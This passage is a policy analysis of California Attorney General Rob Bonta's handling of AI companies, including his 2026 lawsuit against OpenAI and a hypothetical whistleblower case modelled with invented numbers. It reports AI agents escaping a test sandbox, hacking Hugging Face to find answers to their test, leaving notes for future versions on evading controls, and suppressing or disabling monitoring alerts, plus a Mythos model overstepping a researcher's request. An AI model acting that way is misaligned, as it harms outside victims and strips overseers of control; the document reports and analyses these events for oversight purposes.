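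Bonta defended the deal by saying that he had won concessions to protect the charitable assets and put safety first, and that he would monitor the company closely. He could also fairly point out that OpenAI's original plan would have ended the charity's control. If he had sued and lost, he would have got none of these terms. The deal is probably much better than what OpenAI first offered, but it relies heavily on directors who have little independence from the business.

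The agreement's safety terms had been in force for almost nine months when OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The internal committee is supposed to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico report. But the committee's most concrete power is over releases, and the attack happened during an internal test. The engineer's executives are also using an unreleased model, so they might never need the committee's permission.

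### Two disputes with xAI

xAI brought the first dispute itself. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. In late December 2025 xAI sued Bonta in federal court to stop him from enforcing it. The company argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak against its will. A judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued.

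Bonta had little choice about this case, because his office defends state laws when companies challenge them. But such challenges add to the work of enforcing AI law. If Bonta tried to enforce SB 53, a company could bring a similar challenge, and his deputies would have to defend the law as well as prove the violation.

The second dispute shows how fast the office can move. Around the new year, people were using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of real women and children into sexual images, many of which appeared on the social network X. Bonta announced an investigation on January 14, 2026. Two days later he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that the company stop the creation and distribution of the images and explain within five days what it had done. Such a letter has no legal force of its own, but ignoring it makes a later lawsuit easier to justify.

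X announced restrictions on Grok's image editing before Bonta sent the letter, so he cannot take all the credit for them. The investigation was still open in May, and no lawsuit appears to have followed.

Almost everything about the Grok case made it politically easy, and the engineer could offer the office none of the same advantages. Anyone could see the images, the victims were sympathetic, and the law against such material was clear. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, was unpopular with Californian Democrats. Governor Newsom publicly called for an investigation on the day Bonta announced one.

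### Complaints with no known result

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as its first with a "high" capability for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's published safety framework required such a model to have safeguards against its own misbehavior, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

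OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. The company said it had no evidence that this model could, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

This was probably the first serious public allegation under SB 53, which had been in force for less than six weeks. It had a great advantage over the engineer's allegation because the framework and the safety report on the model were both public. But a judge would have had to interpret an ambiguous document that the company itself had written. The maximum penalty for one violation was $1 million. A cautious deputy could reasonably have recommended waiting for a better first case.

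In hindsight, the complaint deserved attention. It was about whether OpenAI had adequate safeguards on models that were good at hacking, and five months later a group of OpenAI's models hacked another company. An investigation in February might have led the office to ask how OpenAI monitored its tests, though it would not necessarily have prevented the hack.

The other complaint came in May 2026, when EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta about OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman had been an early investor. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that the coalition asked him to investigate the contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. It also asked him to compel OpenAI to produce documents on the alleged conflicts of interest, and to confirm that the new structure gave enough oversight of its executives.

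Self-dealing is when people who run a charity use it to benefit themselves. It is one of the oldest concerns of charity regulators, so this complaint suited the office's powers much better than a dispute about AI safeguards. OpenAI could answer that the business, not the Foundation, had signed the contract, and that companies often buy from firms in which an executive has a stake, provided the other directors know and approve. To answer those points, the office would have needed internal documents, which it could have subpoenaed.

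The letter cited Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury had rejected the week before because he had sued too late. The verdict left open whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Bonta's supervision became more important because Musk, the person most determined to press that question in court, had lost his case.

Bonta took no public step in response to either complaint. He may have rejected them, or his deputies may still be working on them, as Becerra's deputies investigated Facebook for 17 months before the public knew. The complainants had a public platform and could ask again, but an engineer who had gone to the office in confidence would find it much harder to apply pressure.

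### The Hugging Face attack

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an OpenAI test that went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, and to get an accurate result it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages.

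The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research computers to one that was connected to the internet. From there, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test.

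OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Republican attorneys general were the first to respond publicly as a group. In early August, 15 of them, including those of Florida and Texas, demanded in a letter that OpenAI preserve its records and stop this kind of testing until it could show the tests were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that they wanted the company to protect from retaliation employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, they were alarmed that an agent had left notes for future versions on how to free themselves from OpenAI's controls.

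California did not sign that letter. Bonta later said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", so he may already have been asking questions privately. He announced a formal investigation in early September, about six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and shortly after the company published a detailed report on the attack. He served the subpoena on September 30.

That same day, Bonta told a business conference that AI safety was "a top priority for our office" and "all hands on deck" (Cheng 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). He acted quickly compared with his office's earlier technology cases, but other authorities had acted before him, judging by the headline of Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

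### The lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, 47 days after serving the subpoena. He named both the business and the OpenAI Foundation, a charity he supervises, as defendants. The complaint's front page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute.

The consumer protection claim is mainly about deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. He also alleges that it broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. By its own account, OpenAI learned about the two-day attack from the victim, which helps Bonta's case because close monitoring should have detected it first.

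Public nuisance is the more ambitious claim. The law protects whole communities, and OpenAI can argue that its agents mainly harmed one company. To answer that objection, Bonta describes a wider pattern of attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. Agents also gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. He argues that any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time.

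If a court accepts that argument, the state could use nuisance law to stop dangerous AI testing before it causes a disaster. If the court rejects it, Bonta would still have the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI promised.

Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to end the alleged practices and the nuisance. According to Xinhua, he also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a much larger figure, but the court orders are probably the most important part of the case.

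### Why not SB 53?

Bonta does not appear to be seeking penalties under SB 53. The complaint's front page does not cite that law, and the $2,500 penalties come from the Unfair Competition Law. He could still use SB 53 indirectly by arguing that a breach of it was an "unlawful" business practice.

One reason is that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, as Cal OES had told lawmakers in August. Scott Wiener told KQED that he still thought his law was strong but that his work on AI was not finished.

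SB 53's rules on public statements and safety frameworks seem to fit Bonta's allegations better. But he would have to show that OpenAI's misleading statements concerned catastrophic risk as the law defines it, or that the policies OpenAI broke were in its published framework. The Unfair Competition Law requires neither and provides for injunctions. Bonta might also want to avoid an early defeat that would narrow SB 53 for later cases.

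The Attorney General's choice is mildly encouraging for the engineer, whose allegation also fits SB 53 badly. It shows that the office will use older laws against a frontier AI company when SB 53 is inadequate. But those laws worked here partly because OpenAI's agents had harmed outsiders.

### Alleged obstruction and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents, according to Xinhua. Bonta alleges that the company refused to give his office detailed information about the rest. He accused OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). He says its answers to the subpoenas consisted of some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages with outsiders.

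When Facebook posed a similar problem, Becerra waited more than a year and then asked a court to enforce his subpoenas, whereas Bonta sued after less than seven weeks. A lawsuit gives the state broader ways to obtain evidence, including sworn testimony from executives, and a judge can punish a party that withholds evidence. Bonta seems to have decided that he already had enough evidence for a case and would get the rest faster by suing.

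However, seven weeks is not long for a company to search its records, and OpenAI may have been negotiating over the scope of the demand, as large companies usually do. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so. He complained that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

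Both sides could be right about OpenAI's openness. The company has published more about its failures than most of its competitors have, and it may also have told the state much less than it knew. The court has not yet tested either account. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's answer was not due before mid-December.

### Evidence from OpenAI's employees

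Hugging Face and OpenAI had both announced the attack, so the office did not need an insider to discover it. The complaint does quote current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The warning reads like part of a public statement. It helps show that people at the company understood the danger, but it is more about the industry's future than OpenAI's conduct in July.

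Former employees could help Bonta prove that the attack was foreseeable. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that while at the company they had worked on what would happen when models became good enough to cheat their way through the systems they ran on. Herbert-Voss said they left partly because this was hard to defend against. Unlike an expert witness speaking about AI in general, Herbert-Voss could testify about what people inside OpenAI were discussing.

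In the autumn, OpenAI fired three more potential witnesses, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluation group, in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported that the three believed OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken. The company said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

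No public evidence connects the firings to Bonta's subpoena, and outsiders cannot tell which account of the firings is right. But the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, the office may find it harder to get information from current OpenAI employees, even though it has more power to protect them than a journalist does. People the company has already fired have less to lose by talking.

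The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's own oversight bodies, beginning with the Safety and Security Committee that Bonta's 2025 agreement relies on, and not to Bonta. They may have contacted him separately, but safety staff seem to think first of people who understand the technical problem and can fix it quickly. They also wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about the pace of AI development. Many employees are therefore willing to criticise the industry's direction in public, which is much safer than giving the state evidence against their own executives.

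### Did the election affect the timing?

Bonta announced the investigation and the subpoena before the November 3 election and sued 13 days after it. This timing has several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bonta wanted votes | A lawsuit before the election | He announced only an investigation and a subpoena |
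| Bonta feared AI donors or a hostile campaign | Little or no public action before the election | He took two public steps |
| Bonta waited for political cover | Action only after other officials had turned on OpenAI | Fifteen states wrote to the company before he opened a formal investigation |
| The case followed the evidence | A lawsuit soon after the subpoena failed, whatever the date | He sued 47 days after serving it |

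Winning votes is the weakest explanation, because Bonta's race was safe and a lawsuit in late October would have drawn more voter attention than a subpoena. He may have thought the announcements were enough, though, since an investigation gives a candidate a good answer to any question about AI.

Fear of the industry could explain the delay, but it doesn't fit much else that Bonta did. OpenAI had given money to the Democratic attorneys general's association, and the super PACs could have attacked Bonta if he had sued in September. But announcing an investigation would already have annoyed the same people. Bonta had also sued Amazon and settled with Meta ten weeks before the election, so he was not generally waiting until he had won to act against technology companies.

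The dates in the complaint support an ordinary legal explanation. Boone reported that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Bonta also cites OpenAI's research report from a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The office therefore finished the complaint in November. It could have added these points to a draft that had been ready for weeks, but it also needed time to see how OpenAI would answer the subpoena.

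It is harder to rule out that political cover influenced Bonta's decision to sue. By the time he did, Republican attorneys general had criticised OpenAI, and at least eight states were suing it over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults. Florida had sued both the company and Altman. Newsom had also turned against the industry. Bonta would probably have investigated anyway, given how serious the attack was, but these developments made him much less likely to look reckless or hostile to business.

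The two most plausible explanations are that Bonta mainly follows the evidence or that he mainly needs cover. Both suggest that the office was acting on a public event, but they predict different responses to a secret one. If he mainly follows the evidence, he should investigate the engineer's access logs even though no other official has heard of them. If he mainly needs cover, he would probably wait until someone else raised the matter. Only the office's internal records could settle this, especially those showing when the deputies first recommended a lawsuit and how Bonta replied.

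Bonta wanted credit for the lawsuit afterwards. In his November 22 newsletter, he wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Any politician would promote a case like this one, so the newsletter is weak evidence of why he brought it. But it does show that he expected his supporters to like the case, even with no election ahead of him.

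### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI is the only frontier AI company that Bonta has sued over the safety of its models. In August 2025 he and other attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to warn them about chatbots that harm children. All 12 received that warning, but his publicly known steps against individual companies differ much more.

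| Company | Who controls it | Known step over its AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A charity that Bonta supervises | Restructuring agreement, subpoenas and a lawsuit |
| xAI | SpaceX | Investigation and cease-and-desist letter over Grok |
| Anthropic | Its board, under a trust that is not a charity | Bonta said in September 2026 that he was looking "very closely" at it |
| Google | Its parent company, Alphabet | None against it alone |
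| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through his shares | None against it alone |

OpenAI's legal form explains part of the difference. Because a charity controls OpenAI, Bonta's lawyers had been studying its structure and safety promises for a year and a half before he let it restructure. They knew OpenAI's lawyers and had a signed agreement to refer to. With Anthropic, Google or Meta, the office would have started with much less knowledge and no power over charitable assets.

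The conduct in each case explains more of the difference. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that a version of its Mythos model had escaped from a test environment after a researcher told it to try. Mythos went further than the researcher asked and found a way to reach the wider internet, but KQED's account doesn't mention an attack on another company. OpenAI's agents carried out a long attack on a business without its consent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told KQED that the same attack by a foreign state would probably have led to an indictment or sanctions.

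By September the difference was smaller, because Mission Local had reported that agents from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' servers. That gave Bonta some reason to treat the three companies alike. Other differences could still matter, including how much damage the agents did, how quickly each company noticed, what it had promised the public and how it answered the office's questions. Most of these facts are not public.

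Comparing the companies by their number of incidents would be misleading. Bonta's office asked about OpenAI's incidents and learned that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Nobody outside Anthropic, Google or Meta knows the equivalent figures for those companies, and no law requires them to publish the numbers. Google may have had very few incidents, or it may not have disclosed them. The office could easily find out by sending all four companies the same written questions. It may already have done so, since the California Department of Justice said it was monitoring the wider industry, and investigative subpoenas are normally secret.

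The attack and OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas explain Bonta's lawsuit against the company well enough without political motives, though these remain possible. Anthropic's employees have given more to Californian Democrats than OpenAI's have, and several of Bonta's AI-linked donors are critics of OpenAI. Musk is also an easy opponent for any Democrat in the state. But Bonta negotiated with OpenAI for more than a year before suing it, and publicly praised its response on child safety during those talks, which would be odd if he were simply acting for its rivals.

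OpenAI's complaint about being singled out does raise a practical problem, because Bonta used the company's own published reports on the attack against it, and other companies could conclude that it is safer to admit nothing. Bonta's best reply is that he is also suing over what OpenAI did not disclose, but the threat of such a suit discourages secrecy only if companies believe he can discover the incidents they hide. Without inspectors of its own, the office would depend on people like the engineer for leads.

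## Would the Attorney General pursue an allegation that AI executives were misusing a model to gain power?

The engineer in the invented case would bring the office a lead of that kind. The engineer claims that a few executives are using an unreleased model to outmanoeuvre the board and collect damaging material on critics and officials, and that this use doesn't appear in the logs the safety team reviews. Whether Bonta pursued it would probably depend on how likely he was to win and how likely the public was to find out if he did nothing.

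### What makes this case unusual

The OpenAI attack and Frances Haugen's documents were public before Bonta acted, but nobody outside the engineer's company knows what the executives are doing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites growing evidence that frontier AI companies use their models internally, sometimes long before release, and suggests they may have strong reasons to keep their best future models entirely in-house. If a model is never released, there are no customers to complain about it. The critics and officials in the executives' files don't know they are targets either.

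The evidence is also hard to interpret. Access records show who used the model and when, but not why, and a gap in the logs could result from concealment, a test or a fault. Perhaps nobody monitored the executives' sessions. Johnson reports that METR, an evaluation group, has told Congress that many frontier AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions to the model, to control test models. LawAI argues that the Attorney General needs specialist help to judge warnings like this one. The state is gaining some of that expertise, though not necessarily in Bonta's office. Someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, the report on SB 53 cited earlier as Ziosi, has since joined Cal OES.

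The engineer knows less than most successful whistleblowers did. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known cases that began between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The engineer has not seen most of what the model produced and cannot rule out that the executives were planning an ordinary reorganisation.

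If the allegation is true, though, the harm could be much greater than in most consumer cases. The executives would have a very capable AI adviser that follows only their instructions, and could use it against the people who are supposed to supervise them.

### A simple model of the decision

Suppose an Attorney General cares only about the political consequences. Pursuing the case, which here means suing the company in public, is worth:

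p × W − (1 − p) × L − C

Shelving it is worth:

−q × B

The terms are:

- p, the chance that the case succeeds, either at trial or through a settlement that looks like a victory;
- W, the credit for succeeding;
- L, the political cost of failing;
- C, the cost in staff time, win or lose;
- q, the chance that the public learns of the ignored warning;
- B, the blame if that happens.

The following numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Let p = 0.3, W = 10, L = 6, C = 1 and B = 15. Pursuing the case scores 3 − 4.2 − 1 = −2.2. If the warning has a 10% chance (q) of becoming public, shelving the case scores −1.5, so the Attorney General shelves it. If q is 40%, shelving scores −6, so the Attorney General pursues it. The choice switches when q is just under 15%.

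The engineer's evidence and the executives' conduct are the same in both versions. Only the risk of exposure differs, and that depends on things like whether the engineer knows a reporter.

Fear of exposure can also lead the Attorney General to file bad lawsuits. When q is 10%, the Attorney General sues only if the chance of success is above 34%, but when q is 40%, a chance of just over 6% is enough.

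### How likely is exposure, and how much would it hurt?

An insider whom the office ignored might well try someone else. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. These figures probably overstate q for an ordinary tip, because the outsiders included regulators as well as journalists and the sample consists of famous cases. Many insiders also give up or never report anything. Even in this sample, where everyone did report, at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their information.

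The best Californian evidence about B is the case of OneWest, a Pasadena bank. In January 2013, after a year's investigation, the leaders of the office's Consumer Law Section asked Attorney General Kamala Harris to sue the bank over its foreclosures. They had found more than a thousand violations in the small share of loans they could examine, and had drafted a complaint, according to The Intercept's *Treasury Nominee Steve Mnuchin's Bank Accused of Widespread Misconduct in Leaked Memo*. Harris never authorised the lawsuit.

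The public found out four years later, when someone leaked the deputies' memo after Donald Trump had chosen OneWest's former chief executive, Steven Mnuchin, as Treasury secretary. Harris, by then a US senator, called it "a decision my office made" and said her office had followed the evidence, according to The Intercept's *Kamala Harris Fails to Explain Why She Didn't Prosecute Steven Mnuchin's Bank* (2017).

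Harris's decision not to sue may have been reasonable. A senior lawyer familiar with the case told CNN (2017) that a new state law had already given consumers most of what the lawsuit could have won. The deputies had been unable to subpoena the bank's records, and Mnuchin's spokesman called the memo and the draft complaint meritless. Axios' *Mnuchin confirmation could draw in Sen. Harris* (2017) noted that Harris might have found the case too hard or had other priorities.

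The leak did Harris little visible harm, and she became vice president four years later. So 15 may be too high a value of B for a typical shelved case, but it could be too low for the engineer's, because voters would be much angrier if the executives did something terrible after the Attorney General had received a warning.

### A quiet inquiry

The Attorney General can investigate the allegation before deciding whether to sue or drop the matter. Deputies could interview the engineer, check whether the access records are genuine and show them to an outside specialist without the company knowing. They could then decide whether to send a confidential subpoena.

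Suppose this inquiry costs an extra 0.5 and has a one-in-four chance of finding strong evidence, which would raise p to 0.9. Otherwise p falls to 0.1 and the office closes the file. (On average, p is still 0.3.) If the closed file later became public, the blame would be only 5, because the Attorney General could show that deputies had looked into the warning.

| Choice | Score if q is 10% | Score if q is 40% |
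|---|---|---|
| Sue now | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Shelve | −1.5 | −6 |
| Inquire quietly, then decide | About 1 | −0.15 |

With these numbers, the inquiry is the best choice in both columns. This is encouraging for the engineer, who mainly needs someone to take a first look.

But an inquiry can go wrong in ways the table leaves out. A subpoena warns the executives, who might destroy records. The inquiry could also stall for years without anyone deciding to close it. And if the deputies find strong evidence, their memo makes it more embarrassing to drop the case, as the OneWest memo did. An Attorney General determined not to fight the company might prefer that the office never open an inquiry.

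### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is the harm the misuse could do. If an Attorney General believed the engineer, they might pursue the case out of duty, however much it hurt them politically. If preventing the harm is worth 20 points to the Attorney General, a 30% chance of success adds 6, and pursuing the case scores 3.8 instead of −2.2. Bonta may well think this way, and many of his deputies probably do. But they would first have to believe the engineer, and people find it easier to doubt a warning that would be inconvenient if true.

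The model also treats q as fixed. If the executives were gaining control of the company, they could use it to find the engineer, frighten colleagues and hide the records. The risk of exposure would then fall as the danger grew, so the Attorney General would have less political reason to act when action was most urgent.

### Changing the facts

The next table starts from the original case with q at 10% and changes a few numbers at a time. These numbers are invented too.

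| Version of the case | New values | Pursue | Shelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | −2.2 | −1.5 |
| The engineer's word alone | p = 0.1, q = 0.05 | −5.4 | −0.75 |
| Complete, authentic logs | p = 0.5, q = 0.2 | 1 | −3 |
| Three witnesses | p = 0.45, q = 0.3 | 0.2 | −4.5 |
| A disliked company | W = 13, L = 4 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| A well-regarded company | W = 7, L = 9 | −5.2 | −1.5 |
| Last year of a term | W = 6, L = 3, B = 8 | −1.3 | −0.8 |

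Documents matter so much because they make the case easier to win and the warning harder to deny if it leaks. Without them, the engineer is one employee accusing powerful people of something nobody else saw, and most attorneys general would probably shelve the case.

Extra witnesses have a similar effect, because any of them could go to the press. They may also be easier to find than the engineer expects, since at least two thirds of the cases in Beri and Baker's sample involved organisations that had faced whistleblowers before. But between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, so colleagues have good reason to stay quiet.

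Under SB 53, if a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a large developer.

The rows on reputation are the most troubling, because a company's popularity has nothing to do with whether its executives are misusing a model. Executives at a company known for caring about safety may even find this kind of misconduct easier to hide, because people would more readily believe that secret access was a precaution.

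Timing has a weaker effect. If Bonta sued in 2030, his successor would have to win the case. Bonta would also face less blame for shelving the allegation that late in his term if a leak took as long as it did with OneWest, because he would have left office before the news came out. He would care much more about a leak if he were running for governor or senator that year.

### What could weaken political motives?

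Career deputies are a limited first safeguard. They can investigate a tip without thinking about the next election and put a recommendation in writing. In the OneWest case, they investigated and recommended suing, but Harris declined. The public could judge her decision against their memo only because someone leaked it.

Recusal, in which officials with a conflict of interest step aside, has sometimes protected an investigation. In 2017 the US attorney general, Jeff Sessions, withdrew from the inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election, and his deputy appointed an independent-minded special counsel to run it. President Trump resented the recusal and forced Sessions out the next year. California's governor couldn't remove an elected Attorney General. But campaign contributions do not require the Attorney General to step aside, and after a recusal the case would probably pass to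 the chief deputy, whom the Attorney General chose.

A defendant can ask a judge to remove a biased government lawyer. In 1985 the California Supreme Court disqualified a lawyer from a city's public nuisance case because he would earn more if he won. An engineer who warns the Attorney General that executives are misusing a model has no equivalent remedy if the office doesn't act on the warning, because there is no case before a judge.

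The annual summary of whistleblower reports that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires from 2027 is less useful than it sounds. It leaves out warnings that nobody reviewed and includes only reports that covered employees made under the act's whistleblower provisions. A warning from an engineer who does not work on the risk of critical safety incidents might not count. The act also does not require the Attorney General to state how many warnings the office shelved, or why.

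The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, has published totals like these for years. It received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and 47 whistleblowers received awards, according to Beri and Baker. Awards can come years after a tip and only follow large penalties, so a tip that earned no award may still have been useful. But the totals don't show whether the SEC dropped a good tip. In California, where there may be only a handful of reports each year, legislators could learn much more by asking how many led to a subpoena.

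Legislators could ask that at a hearing. They have already questioned Cal OES about the Hugging Face attack, which forced the agency to explain its reading of SB 53 in public. But a hearing cannot make the Attorney General sue, and legislators would first need to know about the allegation. SB 53 allows the Attorney General to pass employee reports to the Legislature but does not require it. The engineer could contact a legislator directly, and LawAI notes that California's general whistleblower law protects employees who give information to a public body holding a hearing or inquiry.

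An independent review can go further than a hearing. Harry Markopolos, one of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, began warning the SEC about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud in 2000. After the fraud collapsed in 2008, the SEC's inspector general published a detailed account of how the agency had mishandled the warnings. The account helped to change the agency, but too late to help Madoff's investors. The SEC's leaders are appointed, so the case also shows that an office can ignore a good warning even when its leaders don't face election.

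Local prosecutors are probably the strongest safeguard, because they can bring a case themselves. In 2013 the Los Angeles Times reported that employees of Wells Fargo, a bank based in San Francisco, were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The Los Angeles city attorney sued under the Unfair Competition Law in 2015, before any state or federal agency had taken public action. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million, including $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles.

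San Francisco's city attorney could try something similar with the engineer's company. SB 53 blocks new local rules on catastrophic AI risk but leaves older laws in place. An Attorney General who knew a local office had the same evidence would also have to assume a higher q.

This safeguard has weaknesses too. City and district attorneys are elected, and San Francisco depends even more on AI companies than the state does. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic danger made to the Attorney General or federal authorities, but not those made to a city attorney, so the engineer would have to rely on the general whistleblower law. The Wells Fargo case began with a newspaper investigation and had thousands of customers as victims.

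### The danger of acting too soon

An ambitious Attorney General could also make the opposite mistake and sue when the case would probably fail. In the basic model, credit comes only with success, but in practice some of it comes on the day of filing. If 4 of the 10 points arrive that day, win or lose, pursuing the original case scores 0.6 instead of −2.2, and the Attorney General would sue.

The best-known American example of this mistake is the Duke lacrosse prosecution. In 2006 Mike Nifong, a North Carolina district attorney facing a primary election, publicly accused members of Duke University's lacrosse team of rape. Three were charged, largely on the basis of one woman's inconsistent account. Nifong won his election, but the state's attorney general later declared the three players innocent, and Nifong was disbarred.

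Attorneys general can also use their powers against AI companies for plainly political reasons. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He presented this as a consumer protection matter. Such a demand is easy for an attorney general to make, and companies might respond by making their chatbots more flattering to whoever holds the office.

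The engineer's allegation would be especially hard for an innocent company to disprove. If the engineer claims that executives kept their use of a model out of the logs, the company cannot disprove it by producing clean logs. A public accusation could drive away customers and staff or delay a stock market listing. Any of these would help a rival, even if the state dropped the case a year later.

A rival might therefore encourage a weak allegation, or an employee might make one out of spite or before taking a job elsewhere. Deputies should ask early about the engineer's job offers, shares and disputes with managers. But a bad motive does not make a report false. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample appeared to have a grudge, and all 30 had reported successfully. Rivals can also have good evidence, and the office interviewed Amazon's competitors before suing Amazon.

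The deputies can test the engineer's account without harming anyone's reputation as long as the inquiry stays secret. The risk to an innocent company rises sharply when the Attorney General announces the inquiry, which is also when the Attorney General starts to get credit. Before any announcement, the office should have at least one piece of evidence that does not depend on the engineer's word, such as server records from the company that hosts the model. If the executives seemed about to destroy evidence or use the model against someone, waiting for such evidence could be a worse mistake than acting without it, but the office could ask a judge for an urgent order before holding a press conference.
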